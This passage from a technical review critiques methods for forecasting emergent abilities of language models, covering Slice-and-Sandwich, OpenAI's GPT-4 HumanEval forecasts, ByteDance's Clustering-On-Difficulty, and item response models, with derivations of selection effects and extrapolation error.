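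This shows that the U on those two benchmarks reflects the correct option's probability relative to the other options. The correct option's own probability may still have fallen, since a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% would move the unrescaled score only from −0.998 to −0.999, which is too small to see on a plot. Log probabilities would be a better check. Wu and Lo prefer the rescaled score because it tracks accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.99 on MMLU (0.96 without rescaling), 1.00 on arithmetic (0.93) and 0.88 on Persian-QA (0.60).

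When accuracy was the score, the easiest groups still rose, dipped and rose again. The hard groups fell and then mostly stayed low, with the hardest close to zero. Wu and Lo argue that accuracy doesn't show a model's gradual progress against a distractor until the correct option ranks first. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the U-shaped trend in the hard groups depends on the choice of score.

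### What sorting on noisy scores does by itself

When items are sorted by noisy scores, some of the apparent differences in difficulty are due to luck. Here the same scores also make up each group's curve. The following derivation is an inference from the procedure, not a finding from Wu and Lo's data.

Suppose that no item is harder than any other and that the models below the threshold know nothing. Model *m*'s score on item *i* is *s*ᵢₘ = *μ* + *ε*ᵢₘ, where the noise *ε*ᵢₘ is independent and has variance *σ*ₘ². The item's difficulty *q*ᵢ is its average score over the *M* models below the threshold. Each model contributes 1/*M* of that average, so the covariance between its noise and *q*ᵢ is *σ*ₘ²/*M*. The variance of *q*ᵢ is the models' mean noise variance, written with a bar below, divided by *M*. Dividing one by the other gives

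$$\mathbb{E}[s_{im}\mid q_i] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\overline{\sigma^2}}\,(q_i-\mu),$$

which is exact for normally distributed noise. The groups separate although the items are identical, and they separate most for the noisiest models. A model above the threshold took no part in the sorting, so its expected score is the same in every group.

Now let the noise grow with scale, as it would if slightly larger models became more confident without becoming better informed. Take 24 models below the threshold, eight each with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and let every expected score be −0.60. Sorting into ten groups gives roughly these results:

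| Models | Hardest group | Easiest group | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eight | −0.62 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| Middle eight | −0.67 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| Largest eight below the threshold | −0.75 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| First model above the threshold | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Scores on the hardest group follow a U-shaped curve and scores on the easiest group follow an inverted U, while the average stays flat. If larger models then improve on all items, scores on the easiest group rise again. Noise alone can therefore produce every feature of the pattern, including a reversal at the threshold.

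The twelve Pythia examples fit this closely. On the six easy items, the correct option's average share was 28% for the smallest model, 57% for the middle one and 30% for the largest. On the six hard items, it was 26%, 8% and 18%. An even guess would give 25%. The middle model is far above that on the easy items and far below it on the hard ones, while the largest model is closer to it on both. Wu and Lo chose these items as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

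Some of the noise may come from rounding error in the models' arithmetic. Judging by the rounded figures, the log probabilities of the smallest model's options differ by whole numbers on these items, and those of the middle model by multiples of one half. Wu and Lo ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which represents large numbers less precisely, so rounding probably causes this pattern. An error of half a unit in an option's log probability can change its probability from 25% to 17% or 35%.

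### How much of the pattern could be selection?

The benchmarks without a threshold are the best evidence against a pure selection effect, because sorting on noisy scores should distort them too. They answer the worry only in part. If items truly differ in difficulty, with variance *τ*² between them, the share of the gap between groups that survives in a new model is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\overline{\sigma^2}/M}.$$

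With the noise from the example and a true standard deviation of 0.1 between items, 84% of the gap remains. Weak models already do better than chance on many ARC and HellaSwag items, so real differences in difficulty probably dominate there, and steady improvement would hide a small distortion. A benchmark without a threshold has no natural cutoff for which models to use in sorting the items. If all of them are used, none are left on which the gap between the groups could suddenly shrink.

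The near-zero accuracy of the hardest groups is harder to explain by luck. If 25 models guessed independently among four options, accuracy on the hardest tenth of the items would average about 10%, and with more models it would be closer to 25%. So weak models probably agree on wrong answers to these items, either because the distractors mislead them or because they share habits, such as favoring one letter. Hu and colleagues, who tested items one at a time instead of first sorting them by difficulty, also found more items with declining accuracy on GPQA than chance would produce, though hardly any on MATH.

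*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) has a similar problem. It tested 31 models on 1,485 items from five benchmarks, and small models beat large ones on 115 items, by 28 percentage points on average. Hakim takes the fact that all 115 gaps favor small models as a sign that the effect is systematic, but the items were chosen because small models did better on them. Some such items would turn up by chance even if larger models were never truly worse.

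Hakim then asked seven models to answer the same items briefly. The large models gained 26 points and the small ones lost 3, which Hakim takes as proof that long answers had been causing the errors. We would expect some of that gain from any change of prompt, since the large models had done unusually badly on these items. But by chance alone, the small models should have lost more than 3 points, so brevity may well have helped. Testing the brief prompt on items outside the 115 would show how much.

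Researchers could test whether noise explains Wu and Lo's result by ranking the items with one set of models and plotting the scores of another. They could split the models below the threshold in half, keeping each family together because related models share some of their noise, then swap the halves and average the results. If the groups' opposite trends come from noise, the held-out models' curves will overlap, but if hard items really do contain distractors, the curve for those items will still dip. Another test is to move the cutoff. If the items are ranked using only models below 10^22 FLOPs, a selection effect should make the groups converge just above 10^22, while a real reversal on MMLU should stay near 3 × 10^22.

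## Forecasting a jump from the easy and hard groups

If scores on easy and hard items change while the average stays flat, a forecaster can extrapolate the two groups instead of the average. Wu and Lo (2024) based a forecasting procedure called *Slice-and-Sandwich* on this idea in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The procedure tries to predict the accuracy of models above the emergence threshold using only models below it.

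### The procedure

1. Keep the models trained with less compute than the threshold, and set the larger ones aside for checking.
2. Sort the items into three equal groups by their rescaled Brier scores on the smaller models, as in the previous section.
3. Plot the smaller models' mean scores on the easy group against *x*, the logarithm of training compute, and fit a polynomial of degree 5, *F*ₑ(*x*). Do the same for the hard group with a polynomial of degree 2, *F*ₕ(*x*).
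4. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
5. Fit a straight line *G* that predicts a model's accuracy from its overall Brier score, again using only the smaller models, and use it to convert the averaged curve into accuracy.
6. Add a constant *c*, so that the mean predicted accuracy of the smaller models equals their mean true accuracy.

The forecast is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}(x) = G\!\left(\frac{F_e(x)+F_h(x)}{2}\right) + c.$$

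A degree-2 curve can fall and then rise, which is the shape expected for the hard group, and a degree-5 curve can rise, fall and rise again, which is the shape expected for the easy group.

The forecast leaves out the medium group because its scores lie between those of the other two (the "sandwich" in the name) and are roughly their average. If the three groups score −0.30, −0.60 and −0.80, for example, the true average is −0.567, but the average of the outer two is −0.55. The error is a third of the distance between the medium group and the midpoint of the other two. The constant *c* removes this error on average for the smaller models, but can't correct it if the medium group moves away from the midpoint at larger scales.

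### Results on four benchmarks

Wu and Lo compared the procedure with a sigmoid fit to the aggregate performance of the same smaller models. They plot the results but give no error figures, so the comparison relies on judging by eye how well the curves match.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, which the sigmoid missed. Its forecast was too high for the easy group and too low for the hard group, so the average of the two was more accurate than either. On arithmetic, the sigmoid gave what the paper calls a "seemingly decent forecast", but it missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich captured. The paper also reports an improvement over the sigmoid on Persian-QA.

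Their fourth test, on analogical similarity, is harder because accuracy falls slightly before it jumps. The sigmoid predicted a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise but somewhat overestimated its size. They published no forecasts for Hindu knowledge or conceptual combinations, the other two benchmarks on which they reported opposite trends.

The forecasts extrapolate much further on some benchmarks than on others. The largest models used about 10^24 FLOPs, which is roughly 30 times the cutoff for MMLU, 16 times for arithmetic and only 5 times for Persian-QA.

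The step from Brier score to accuracy worked well. Accuracy and Brier score vary little near chance, yet the line fitted to the small models also described the large ones closely on MMLU and arithmetic. Forecasts that go through loss instead often fail when converting loss to accuracy. The rescaled Brier score avoids much of this problem because it stays close to accuracy, but that also makes it harder to extrapolate.

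### Hard-Lift

A simpler variant, *Hard-Lift*, ignores the easy group. It shifts the hard group's degree-2 curve up by a constant so that the curve equals the true average over all items at the top of the training range. It then converts the shifted curve into accuracy with the same line *G*. This assumes that the whole benchmark will improve as fast as its hardest third.

Hard-Lift beat the sigmoid on MMLU and Persian-QA but lost to it on arithmetic. The degree-2 curve underestimated the hard group on both MMLU and arithmetic. This probably mattered little to the comparison on MMLU, where the sigmoid missed the rise altogether, but on arithmetic the sigmoid's forecast was already fair. Wu and Lo take the result as further support for splitting items by difficulty.

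Hard-Lift could also predict a jump that isn't real. As the previous section described, sorting items by noisy scores can push the groups apart even if the items are identical. Suppose this effect grows and then shrinks with scale, so that the hard group scores −0.62, −0.75 and −0.68 at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, while the true average stays at −0.60. A degree-2 curve through these points gives −0.41 at 10^23. Hard-Lift adds 0.08 and predicts that the average will jump to −0.33. At 10^24, even the unshifted curve is above 0, the highest possible score.

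### What does the split contribute?

In the same example, the easy group's scores are −0.58, −0.45 and −0.52, a mirror image of the hard group's. A degree-2 curve through those points gives −0.79 at 10^23. Averaging this with the hard group's −0.41 gives −0.60, the correct forecast. Using the same kind of curve for both groups removes the false alarm.

This cancellation is a general property of least-squares polynomials. Write *P*_d[*y*] for the polynomial of degree *d* fitted to scores *y*. Fitting the average of two sets of scores gives the same curve as averaging the two fits, as long as the degree and the models are the same. If Slice-and-Sandwich used one degree for both groups, fitting them separately would make no difference at all. With the degrees it does use, the averaged curve is

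$$\frac{P_5[e]+P_2[h]}{2} = P_5\!\left[\frac{e+h}{2}\right] - \frac{P_5[h]-P_2[h]}{2},$$

where *e* and *h* are the easy and hard scores. The first term on the right needs no separate fits. The second removes half of whatever a degree-5 curve would add to the hard group beyond a degree-2 curve. So the benefit of treating the groups separately depends entirely on giving them different degrees, and the degrees come from the forecaster's beliefs about the two shapes.

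Wu and Lo compare their method only with a sigmoid fitted to accuracy, which differs in the score, the type of curve and the use of groups, so any of the three could explain the improvement. A natural control would be to fit one polynomial to the Brier score of the whole benchmark. The sigmoid is also a weak baseline, since van Adrichem and colleagues found it nearly unconstrained on flat data. Another control would be to divide the items at random, fit a degree-5 polynomial to one half and a degree-2 polynomial to the other, and see whether the forecast still shows a jump.

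### Robustness checks

Wu and Lo varied the polynomial degrees, the training cutoff and the number of groups. For the easy group, degree 5 worked, degree 3 worked except on Persian-QA, and degree 7 did not forecast well. For the hard group, degree 2 worked, but degrees 4 and 6 did not. They attribute this to the usual tradeoff between a low-degree curve, which can miss a turning point, and a high-degree curve, which follows the noise.

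The table shows how severe the noise problem can be. It gives the calculated standard error of the extended curve for 25 hypothetical models, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^20 to 3.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, whose scores scatter around a true polynomial trend with a standard deviation of 0.01. Scores can only range from −1 to 0.

| Forecast at (FLOPs) | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
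| 10^23 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| 10^24 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 1.8 |

Averaging with the hard group halves the easy group's error, but at ten times the cutoff a degree-5 curve would still be almost useless. These figures are rough, because real models aren't evenly spaced. Still, the published degree-5 forecasts look much better than the calculation suggests they should. Choosing the degree after seeing the full curves may partly explain this.

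For the second check, they lowered the cutoff in two steps, to about 63% and then 40% of the threshold. On MMLU, this means fitting the forecast to models below 3.2 × 10^22, 2.0 × 10^22 or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. Most forecasts kept a similar shape. With degree 5 for the easy group, the MMLU forecast failed at the middle cutoff but worked at the lowest, where it had fewer models and had to extrapolate further. This would be expected if a few models near the cutoff can change the curve substantially. Degree 3 avoided this failure, but its Persian-QA forecast was too flat at all three cutoffs and became flatter as the cutoff fell. Neither degree worked in every case, and a forecaster would have had to choose between them before seeing the outcome.

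Using five or seven groups instead of three made little difference, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The fits still used degree 5 for all the easier groups and degree 2 for all the harder ones, and left out the middle group. Averaging fits of the same degree is the same as fitting the average, so the seven-group version amounts to fitting one curve to the easiest 43% of items and another to the hardest 43%. The only real change is that it leaves out the middle seventh of the items instead of the middle third.

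### How much of the forecast is hindsight?

Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on an accuracy curve that included the large models they were trying to predict, then cut the training set at that threshold. They therefore knew before forecasting that a jump exists and that it begins just past the last training model. Lowering the cutoff makes the forecast depend less on this knowledge, but they lowered it by only a factor of 2.5 in compute and still chose the cutoffs by counting down from the known threshold.

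The paper presents the method as a way to predict both the threshold and the scores beyond it, but never derives a predicted threshold in FLOPs and compares it with the actual one. That would require a rule for reading the threshold off the forecast, such as taking the compute at which predicted accuracy first exceeds chance by 5 points. The plots are better evidence about whether a rise is coming than about when it will start.

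The choice of polynomial degrees also uses hindsight. They chose degree 5 for the easy group and degree 2 for the hard group "in response to our observation" of the two patterns, on curves that ran past the threshold. This matters most for the easy group because, in their account, the jump begins when that group stops getting worse and starts to improve, at roughly the threshold. Models below the threshold can at best show the decline slowing, so the upturn in the forecast has to come from the shape of the polynomial. The degree-2 curve similarly builds in an upturn for the hard group. Even if that group's decline only slows as it approaches a floor, the fitted curve will eventually turn upward and rise at an increasing rate.

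Neither polynomial has to level off, so the fitted curves can rise past the maximum possible scores, which are 0 for the Brier score and 100% for accuracy. A forecaster could avoid impossible values by fitting a transformed score that stays in range, though this wouldn't fix the turning points. Wu and Lo leave the search for better functions to future work.

### Written answers

They also caution that some emergent benchmarks may not show the two opposite trends, and limit the method to multiple-choice tasks. For tasks with written answers, the method would need a continuous score that separates easy items from hard ones and tracks the accuracy people care about.

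Counting wrong tokens met neither requirement on the word-unscrambling task, so they tried a similarity score. A text encoder turns the model's output and the correct answer into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. They set the score to zero if the output contains any character that the answer lacks. This score separated the three groups clearly, but it was so loosely related to exact-match accuracy that even a perfect forecast of it would be of little use.

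All three groups followed an inverted U and then improved steadily, each turning at a different level of compute. Exact-match accuracy on this task has an emergence threshold, so a jump may not require easy and hard items to move in opposite directions. It is hard to be sure, though, because the score is so loosely tied to accuracy.

### Using the method without hindsight

A developer whose models all score near chance doesn't know whether the threshold is just ahead, far away or nonexistent. The most direct way to adapt the method is to treat every available model as a training model and fix the polynomial degrees in advance. Ranking the items with some model families and fitting the curves to others would keep the sorting noise out of the curves.

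A developer can check whether the forecast is stable by refitting the curves without the largest model, then without the two largest, and so on. If the forecast switches between a jump and a flat line, as the MMLU forecast's failure at one cutoff suggests it might, the developer has learned little about the next model. If the curves predict a rise across several polynomial degrees and cutoffs, the developer has reason to test the next model more carefully, but the polynomials can't reliably predict its score.

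The weight such a warning deserves depends on the method's rate of false alarms, which nobody can estimate from four benchmarks that all turned out to have a jump. Wu and Lo published no forecasts for their three benchmarks without a threshold, which would be an easy test because scores on them improve steadily. A harder test would use benchmarks where scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute. It would cut off the method's training data at many points in that range and count how often the method predicts a jump within the next tenfold increase in compute. Wu and Lo advise against relying on any single method, because it could raise false alarms or miss jumps.

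## Grouping items by the shape of their scaling curves

In 2023, before Wu and Lo proposed Slice-and-Sandwich, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on separate groups of items by extrapolation, using the same two-constant formula for every group. Researchers at ByteDance later grouped items by how their pass rates change across a series of models, and tried to turn the groups' forecasts into a forecast for the full benchmark.

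### OpenAI's difficulty groups

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts for HumanEval. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 programming problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For the problems *P* in a group, it fitted

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log p_i(C) = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where *p*ᵢ(*C*) is the pass rate on problem *i*, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. The models in the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

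Suppose *k* is about 0.3, so that the left side halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If every problem in the group has the same pass rate and the left side starts at 12, it falls to 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75. The pass rate then rises from 0.0006% to 0.25%, 5%, 22% and 47%. On an ordinary test with one answer per problem, this would look like an ability emerging, but the first two pass rates determine the whole curve. Those two are hard to measure, because a pass rate of 0.0006% means one success in about 160,000 attempts.

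OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It plotted the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Its predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI gave no error figures and didn't explain the miss. The formula may have predicted too high a pass rate because it sends every pass rate toward 100%, while an ambiguous problem or a faulty test can keep the true rate lower. Sorting problems by noisy pass rates may also have made the easiest group look easier than it was.

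Using logarithms limits this method in two ways. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once. That excludes the problems on which an ability has yet to appear. The mean log pass rate can also differ from the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time, its average score is 41%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9%. The two figures are close only when the problems in a group are about equally hard.

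### How Clustering-On-Difficulty works

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) introduces a method called *Clustering-On-Difficulty*. It starts with eight models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, a chosen checkpoint and the ones just before and after it each answer every item 100 times. Averaging over the three checkpoints gives one pass rate per item and model, so each item has a list of eight pass rates, ordered by model size.

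An item's list of pass rates contains more information than a single difficulty number. An item with pass rates of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 has the same average as an item that every model solves 20% of the time, but only the first is improving. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, also from 2023, gives two real examples from HumanEval. As models grew from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on the easy item rose from 0.4% to 80%, while the pass rate on the hard item reached only 0.8%.

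Xu and colleagues first remove the items that no small model solved. They group the rest with a modified version of the MeanShift algorithm, which treats each item's list as a point in space. MeanShift moves a starting point to the average of all items within a fixed radius and repeats this until the point stops moving, which happens where items are dense. Items that lead to the same dense spot form a cluster, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

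The modification keeps the clusters tight. After each round, the algorithm removes items that are farther than the radius from their cluster's center and breaks up clusters with fewer than ten items. It then runs again on the leftover items until nothing changes. The radius comes from the data but can't exceed 0.3. An item whose pass rate differs from the cluster's average by 10 points at all eight sizes is 0.28 from the center, just inside that limit. Items that never fit a cluster count as outliers. In an early version of the paper, they made up 3% to 5% of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), but 34% of BIG-Bench Hard, where the pass rates on some items go up and down with little overall improvement.

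For each cluster, the forecaster fits the mean pass rate against compute with

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}.$$

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *a* and *b* set how the curve rises, and *c* lowers the highest reachable score. With *g* = 0, that score is *e*^(−*c*), which is 90% for *c* = 0.1 and 37% for *c* = 1. If *g* and *c* are both zero, this is OpenAI's formula, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, while Xu and colleagues average the pass rates themselves. If only *c* is zero, it is the formula Krajewski and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks.

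A filter then keeps the clusters with *a* > 1, *b* > 0.1 and *c* between 0 and 1. It discards clusters that hardly improve with compute or that seem to level off at a low score. The remaining clusters form the *predictable subset*. Its forecast is the average of their extrapolated curves, weighted by cluster size.

The last step converts a score on the subset into a score on the full benchmark, using a smooth curve (a cubic smoothing spline) fitted to the small models' scores on both. Xu and colleagues fix the ends of the curve so that 0% and 100% on the subset correspond to 0% and 100% on the full benchmark. They also add the scores of an existing model about as large as their target, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which they call an *anchor*.

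### Why the items in a cluster should be alike

Xu and colleagues justify clustering with a theorem about averages. Write *L*ᵢ = −log *p*ᵢ for item *i*. If the item has one correct answer and the model writes nothing else, *L*ᵢ is the model's total loss on the answer's tokens. Scaling laws describe the mean of these losses, *μ*, but the benchmark score is the mean of *e*^(−*L*ᵢ). To compare them, write *L*ᵢ = *μ* + *δ*ᵢ and expand the exponential:

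$$e^{-L_i} = e^{-\mu}\left(1-\delta_i+\frac{\delta_i^2}{2}-\dots\right).$$

The deviations *δ*ᵢ average to zero and their squares average to the variance *σ*², so for small deviations

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-L_i} \approx e^{-\mu} + e^{-\mu}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The score is therefore higher than the value calculated from the mean loss alone, and the excess grows with the spread in difficulty. Because both *μ* and *σ*² change with compute, a power law in the mean loss doesn't give a simple curve for the score of a mixed benchmark. Within a cluster of similar items, *σ*² is small and the simple curve is a good approximation.

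The printed theorem gives a different correction, *σ*²/(2*μ*), where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the losses. The error comes from one step of the proof in the appendix. The lemma used there is correct. For positive numbers that are close together, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by about their variance divided by twice their mean. The numbers being averaged are the pass rates, but the proof substitutes the mean and variance of the losses. The pass rates have a mean of about *e*^(−*μ*) and a variance of about *e*^(−2*μ*)*σ*², and using these values gives the correction derived above.

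The difference is large, as three pairs of items show. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Losses of the two items | Mean pass rate | Pass rate at the mean loss | True gap | Derived correction | Printed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 20.9% | 13.5% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 25 |
| 9 and 11 | 0.0070% | 0.0045% | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 5.0 |

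The printed version is worst for items that models almost never solve, where it would add 5 points to a score of nearly zero. It doesn't affect the forecasts, because the fitted curve omits the correction. The argument for grouping similar items also still holds.

The correct version does show a weakness in the clustering, though. The spread of the *logarithms* of the pass rates matters, but the algorithm measures distances between the pass rates themselves. Suppose the largest of the small models solves one item 0.1% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the smaller ones solve both even less often. The two items are then less than 0.14 apart and can easily share a cluster. If the loss on both halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the next tenfold increase raises their pass rates to 3% and 22%. Clusters of hard items may therefore be less uniform than they look.

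The theorem also assumes a unique answer with no reasoning before it. On GSM8K or MATH, models usually write out their working, and many different texts lead to the right number, so the pass rate is not a simple function of the loss on one answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also exclude tasks scored by comparing the probabilities of listed options, the only tasks Wu and Lo's method can handle.

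### The test on a 70-billion-parameter model

The target was a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the published compute figures, the largest model in the ladder used about 1/27 of the target's compute, and all eight together used about 5%. The prediction therefore extrapolates by a factor of about 27 in compute, much less than OpenAI's factor of 1,000.

The test covered eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA (trivia questions), AGIEval (questions from school and professional exams) and DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic). Xu and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 1.55 percentage points in the ICLR 2026 version. The best aggregate fit, an exponential curve through each benchmark's total score, had a mean error of 3.10. A more flexible aggregate formula had an error of 5.17, mainly because its prediction for BIG-Bench Hard was off by 13 points.

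The table gives the errors in percentage points. The last column is the difference between Qwen2-72B's score and the target model's, which is the error from predicting that the target model will score the same as Qwen2-72B.

| Benchmark | Aggregate fit | Clustering, no anchor | Clustering with anchor | Copying Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.00 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 3.86 | 3.99 | 0.79 | 5.06 |
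| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 2.38 | 1.97 | 3.57 |
| MBPP | 1.75 | 1.59 | 2.42 | 3.60 |
| AGIEval | 6.00 | 4.98 | 1.64 | 5.96 |
| DROP | 4.11 | 2.86 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.72 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 3.10 | 2.65 | 1.55 | 2.62 |

The full method was better than the aggregate fit on six benchmarks, and its largest error was 2.68 points, compared with 6.00 for the aggregate fit. The smaller maximum error may be the more useful result for a developer who has to rely on every forecast.

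Removing the anchor reduces the method's advantage over the aggregate fit from 1.5 points (standard error 0.7) to 0.45 points (standard error about 0.44). The mean error without the anchor is 2.65 points, which is no better than copying Qwen2-72B's scores. Even the full method's advantage is uncertain, since it is measured on only eight benchmarks and a single target model.

The anchor, Qwen2-72B, seems to improve the forecast because the relation between the subset and the full benchmark carries over from one model to another. Its own scores are too far from the target to explain the small errors. On AGIEval, it is 6 points from the target, but adding it to the mapping reduces the error to 1.6. On MATH, it is 5 points away, and the error is 0.8. As a control, Xu and colleagues added Qwen2-72B to the aggregate fit as one more data point, which left the mean error almost unchanged at 3.08.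 This is good evidence that the predictable subset makes better use of the outside model than a single curve does.

### Clustering, filtering or mapping?

In ablations, Xu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Dropping the filter raised the mean error from 1.55 to 2.61, dropping the anchor raised it to 2.65, and replacing the modified MeanShift with plain K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every item to one of a preset number of clusters, raised it to 3.06. These increases add up to 3.67 points, more than twice the full method's advantage over the aggregate fit, so the parts evidently depend on each other and the improvement can't be divided into separate contributions from each.

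K-means assigns every item to a cluster, so items with irregular curves distort the clusters. In an earlier comparison on four benchmarks, plain K-means had an error of 9 points on BIG-Bench Hard and an average of 2 on the other three. Adding a distance limit, which let K-means leave items out, reduced the BIG-Bench Hard error to 2.2. Plain MeanShift did about as well as the modified K-means, with a mean error of 1.68 points against 1.66, though its largest error was higher (3.1 against 2.2). The choice of algorithm therefore seems to matter less than being able to leave out items that fit no cluster.

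More than half of the total benefit from filtering came from BIG-Bench Hard, where the error was 5.3 points without the filter and 0.5 with it. On MATH, MBPP and MMLU-Pro, the forecasts were slightly better without the filter. Xu and colleagues describe the method as "not overly sensitive" to the thresholds, and this holds for *a* and *b*. But lowering the limit on *c* from 1 to 0.5, which discards clusters with a ceiling below about 61%, raised the mean error to 2.21.

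A variant with no mapping comes closest to testing grouping alone. It sorts the items with K-means, extrapolates every cluster and adds up the results. Its mean error was 2.24 and its largest was 5.26. It beat the aggregate fit without using an outside model, so separate curves probably do help. However, it also beat the full method with plain K-means, which is puzzling. Filtering and mapping can apparently make a forecast worse when the underlying clusters are poor.

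One missing control is to remove the outliers and the clusters that fail the filter, fit one curve to the average of the remaining items, and apply the same mapping with the same anchor. If the error stayed near 1.55, the gain would come from choosing well-behaved items rather than from extrapolating the clusters separately. The choice of formula also affects the error. On three benchmarks in the earlier version, fixing *c* at zero, so that every cluster could reach 100%, raised the mean error from 1.5 to 3.2 points.

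Xu and colleagues also predicted the scores of a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The mean error was 3.11 points, against 3.95 for the aggregate fit, but the maximum error was larger. A second test covered the last phase of training, when developers often switch to higher-quality data and scores change quickly. The team gave the small models a proportionate version of this phase, kept the old clusters, and predicted the 70-billion-parameter model's scores after another trillion tokens. The mean error was 2.18 points, with the forecast 3.7 points too high for MATH and 4.8 points too low for TriviaQA.

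All of these are backtests, and the researchers changed the method while they could see the target's scores. An earlier version of the paper used a polynomial of degree 4 to map scores on the subset to scores on the full benchmark, and described it as the best choice. The later version uses a spline. The abstract of the earlier version, as posted in 2025, gives a mean error of 1.36, but the eight errors in its results average 1.63. The numbers for the 70-billion-parameter model stayed in the same range across versions, so the choice of mapping probably didn't create the result. But the method has about seven settings, and only a forecast with all of them fixed beforehand would show how well the defaults work on a new model.

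### Items that no small model can solve

Items whose eight pass rates are all zero are crucial for forecasting emergence. Xu and colleagues remove them before clustering because they would lower the curves of clusters with low but rising pass rates, and because, in their words, "we cannot estimate when emergence will occur" for such items. Testing three checkpoints instead of one leaves fewer of these items, since one success in 300 attempts at any size is enough to keep an item.

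The removed items still count in the final score, and only the mapping accounts for them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 800 are in the predictable subset and 200 are items that no small model has solved. Every small model's full score is then exactly 80% of its subset score. If the target model reaches 90% on the subset, its full score is 72% if it fails all the remaining items and 92% if it solves them all. The small models' results don't narrow this range. The fixed point at 100% forces the curve to turn upward somewhere, but doesn't determine where.

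Using an outside model as an anchor narrows the range of possible full scores. If an existing model also scores 90% on the subset and solves a quarter of the other 200 items, its full score is 77%, and the curve will pass through that point. The results fit this account. On MATH, where the subset leaves out many hard items, the anchor cut the error from 4.0 to 0.8 points. On MMLU-Pro, where the subset had about 94% of the items in the earlier version, the anchor made almost no difference.

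The forecast for newly solvable items therefore comes largely from a model that can already solve some of them. A company catching up with its competitors can use their models for this. The developer of the most capable model has no such model to use, so the relevant figure for that developer is the mean error of 2.65. Xu and colleagues also found the method unsatisfactory for smaller targets, such as forecasting a model of 10 billion parameters from models of up to 2 billion. Many items then show no success or only the first signs of it, and Xu and colleagues recommend extrapolating single items instead.

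It is also unsafe to assume that unsolved items will all stay unsolved or will improve together. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) sorted results from models that answer questions about images, and measured scale by compute at inference rather than in training. In the group with accuracy below 20%, the average probability of the correct option rose by only 0.014 between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, but 32% of cases gained more than 0.05 and 28% lost more than 0.05.

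Another way to handle items with no signal is to make them easier until a signal appears. Van Adrichem and colleagues give small models hints of increasing strength and fit accuracy as a joint function of the amount of help and the model's scale. They then set the help to zero to forecast accuracy on the original benchmark. For the largest model in each family, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. The method depends on more help affecting accuracy in much the same way as more scale, which they found on the benchmarks they tested. Unlike the anchor, it doesn't need a stronger model that has already solved the items.

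## Item response models with ability tied to training compute

Clustering extrapolates each group of items from that group's own results, so it can't forecast items that no small model solves. Item response models link easy and hard items by assuming that a single number, a model's *ability*, determines its chance of success on every item in a benchmark. If this assumption holds, a forecaster can measure ability on items that small models solve, extend the trend in ability to higher compute, and calculate the success rate on harder items whose difficulty is already known.

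### Three versions of the item curve

The simplest version, the *Rasch* or *one-parameter* model, gives language model *m* an ability *θ*ₘ and item *i* a difficulty *b*ᵢ. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{mi} = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i).$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7.

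The *two-parameter* model lets some curves be steeper than others by giving each item a discrimination *a*ᵢ > 0. The *three-parameter* model adds a floor *c*ᵢ for lucky guesses:

$$p_{mi} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big), \qquad p_{mi} = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big).$$

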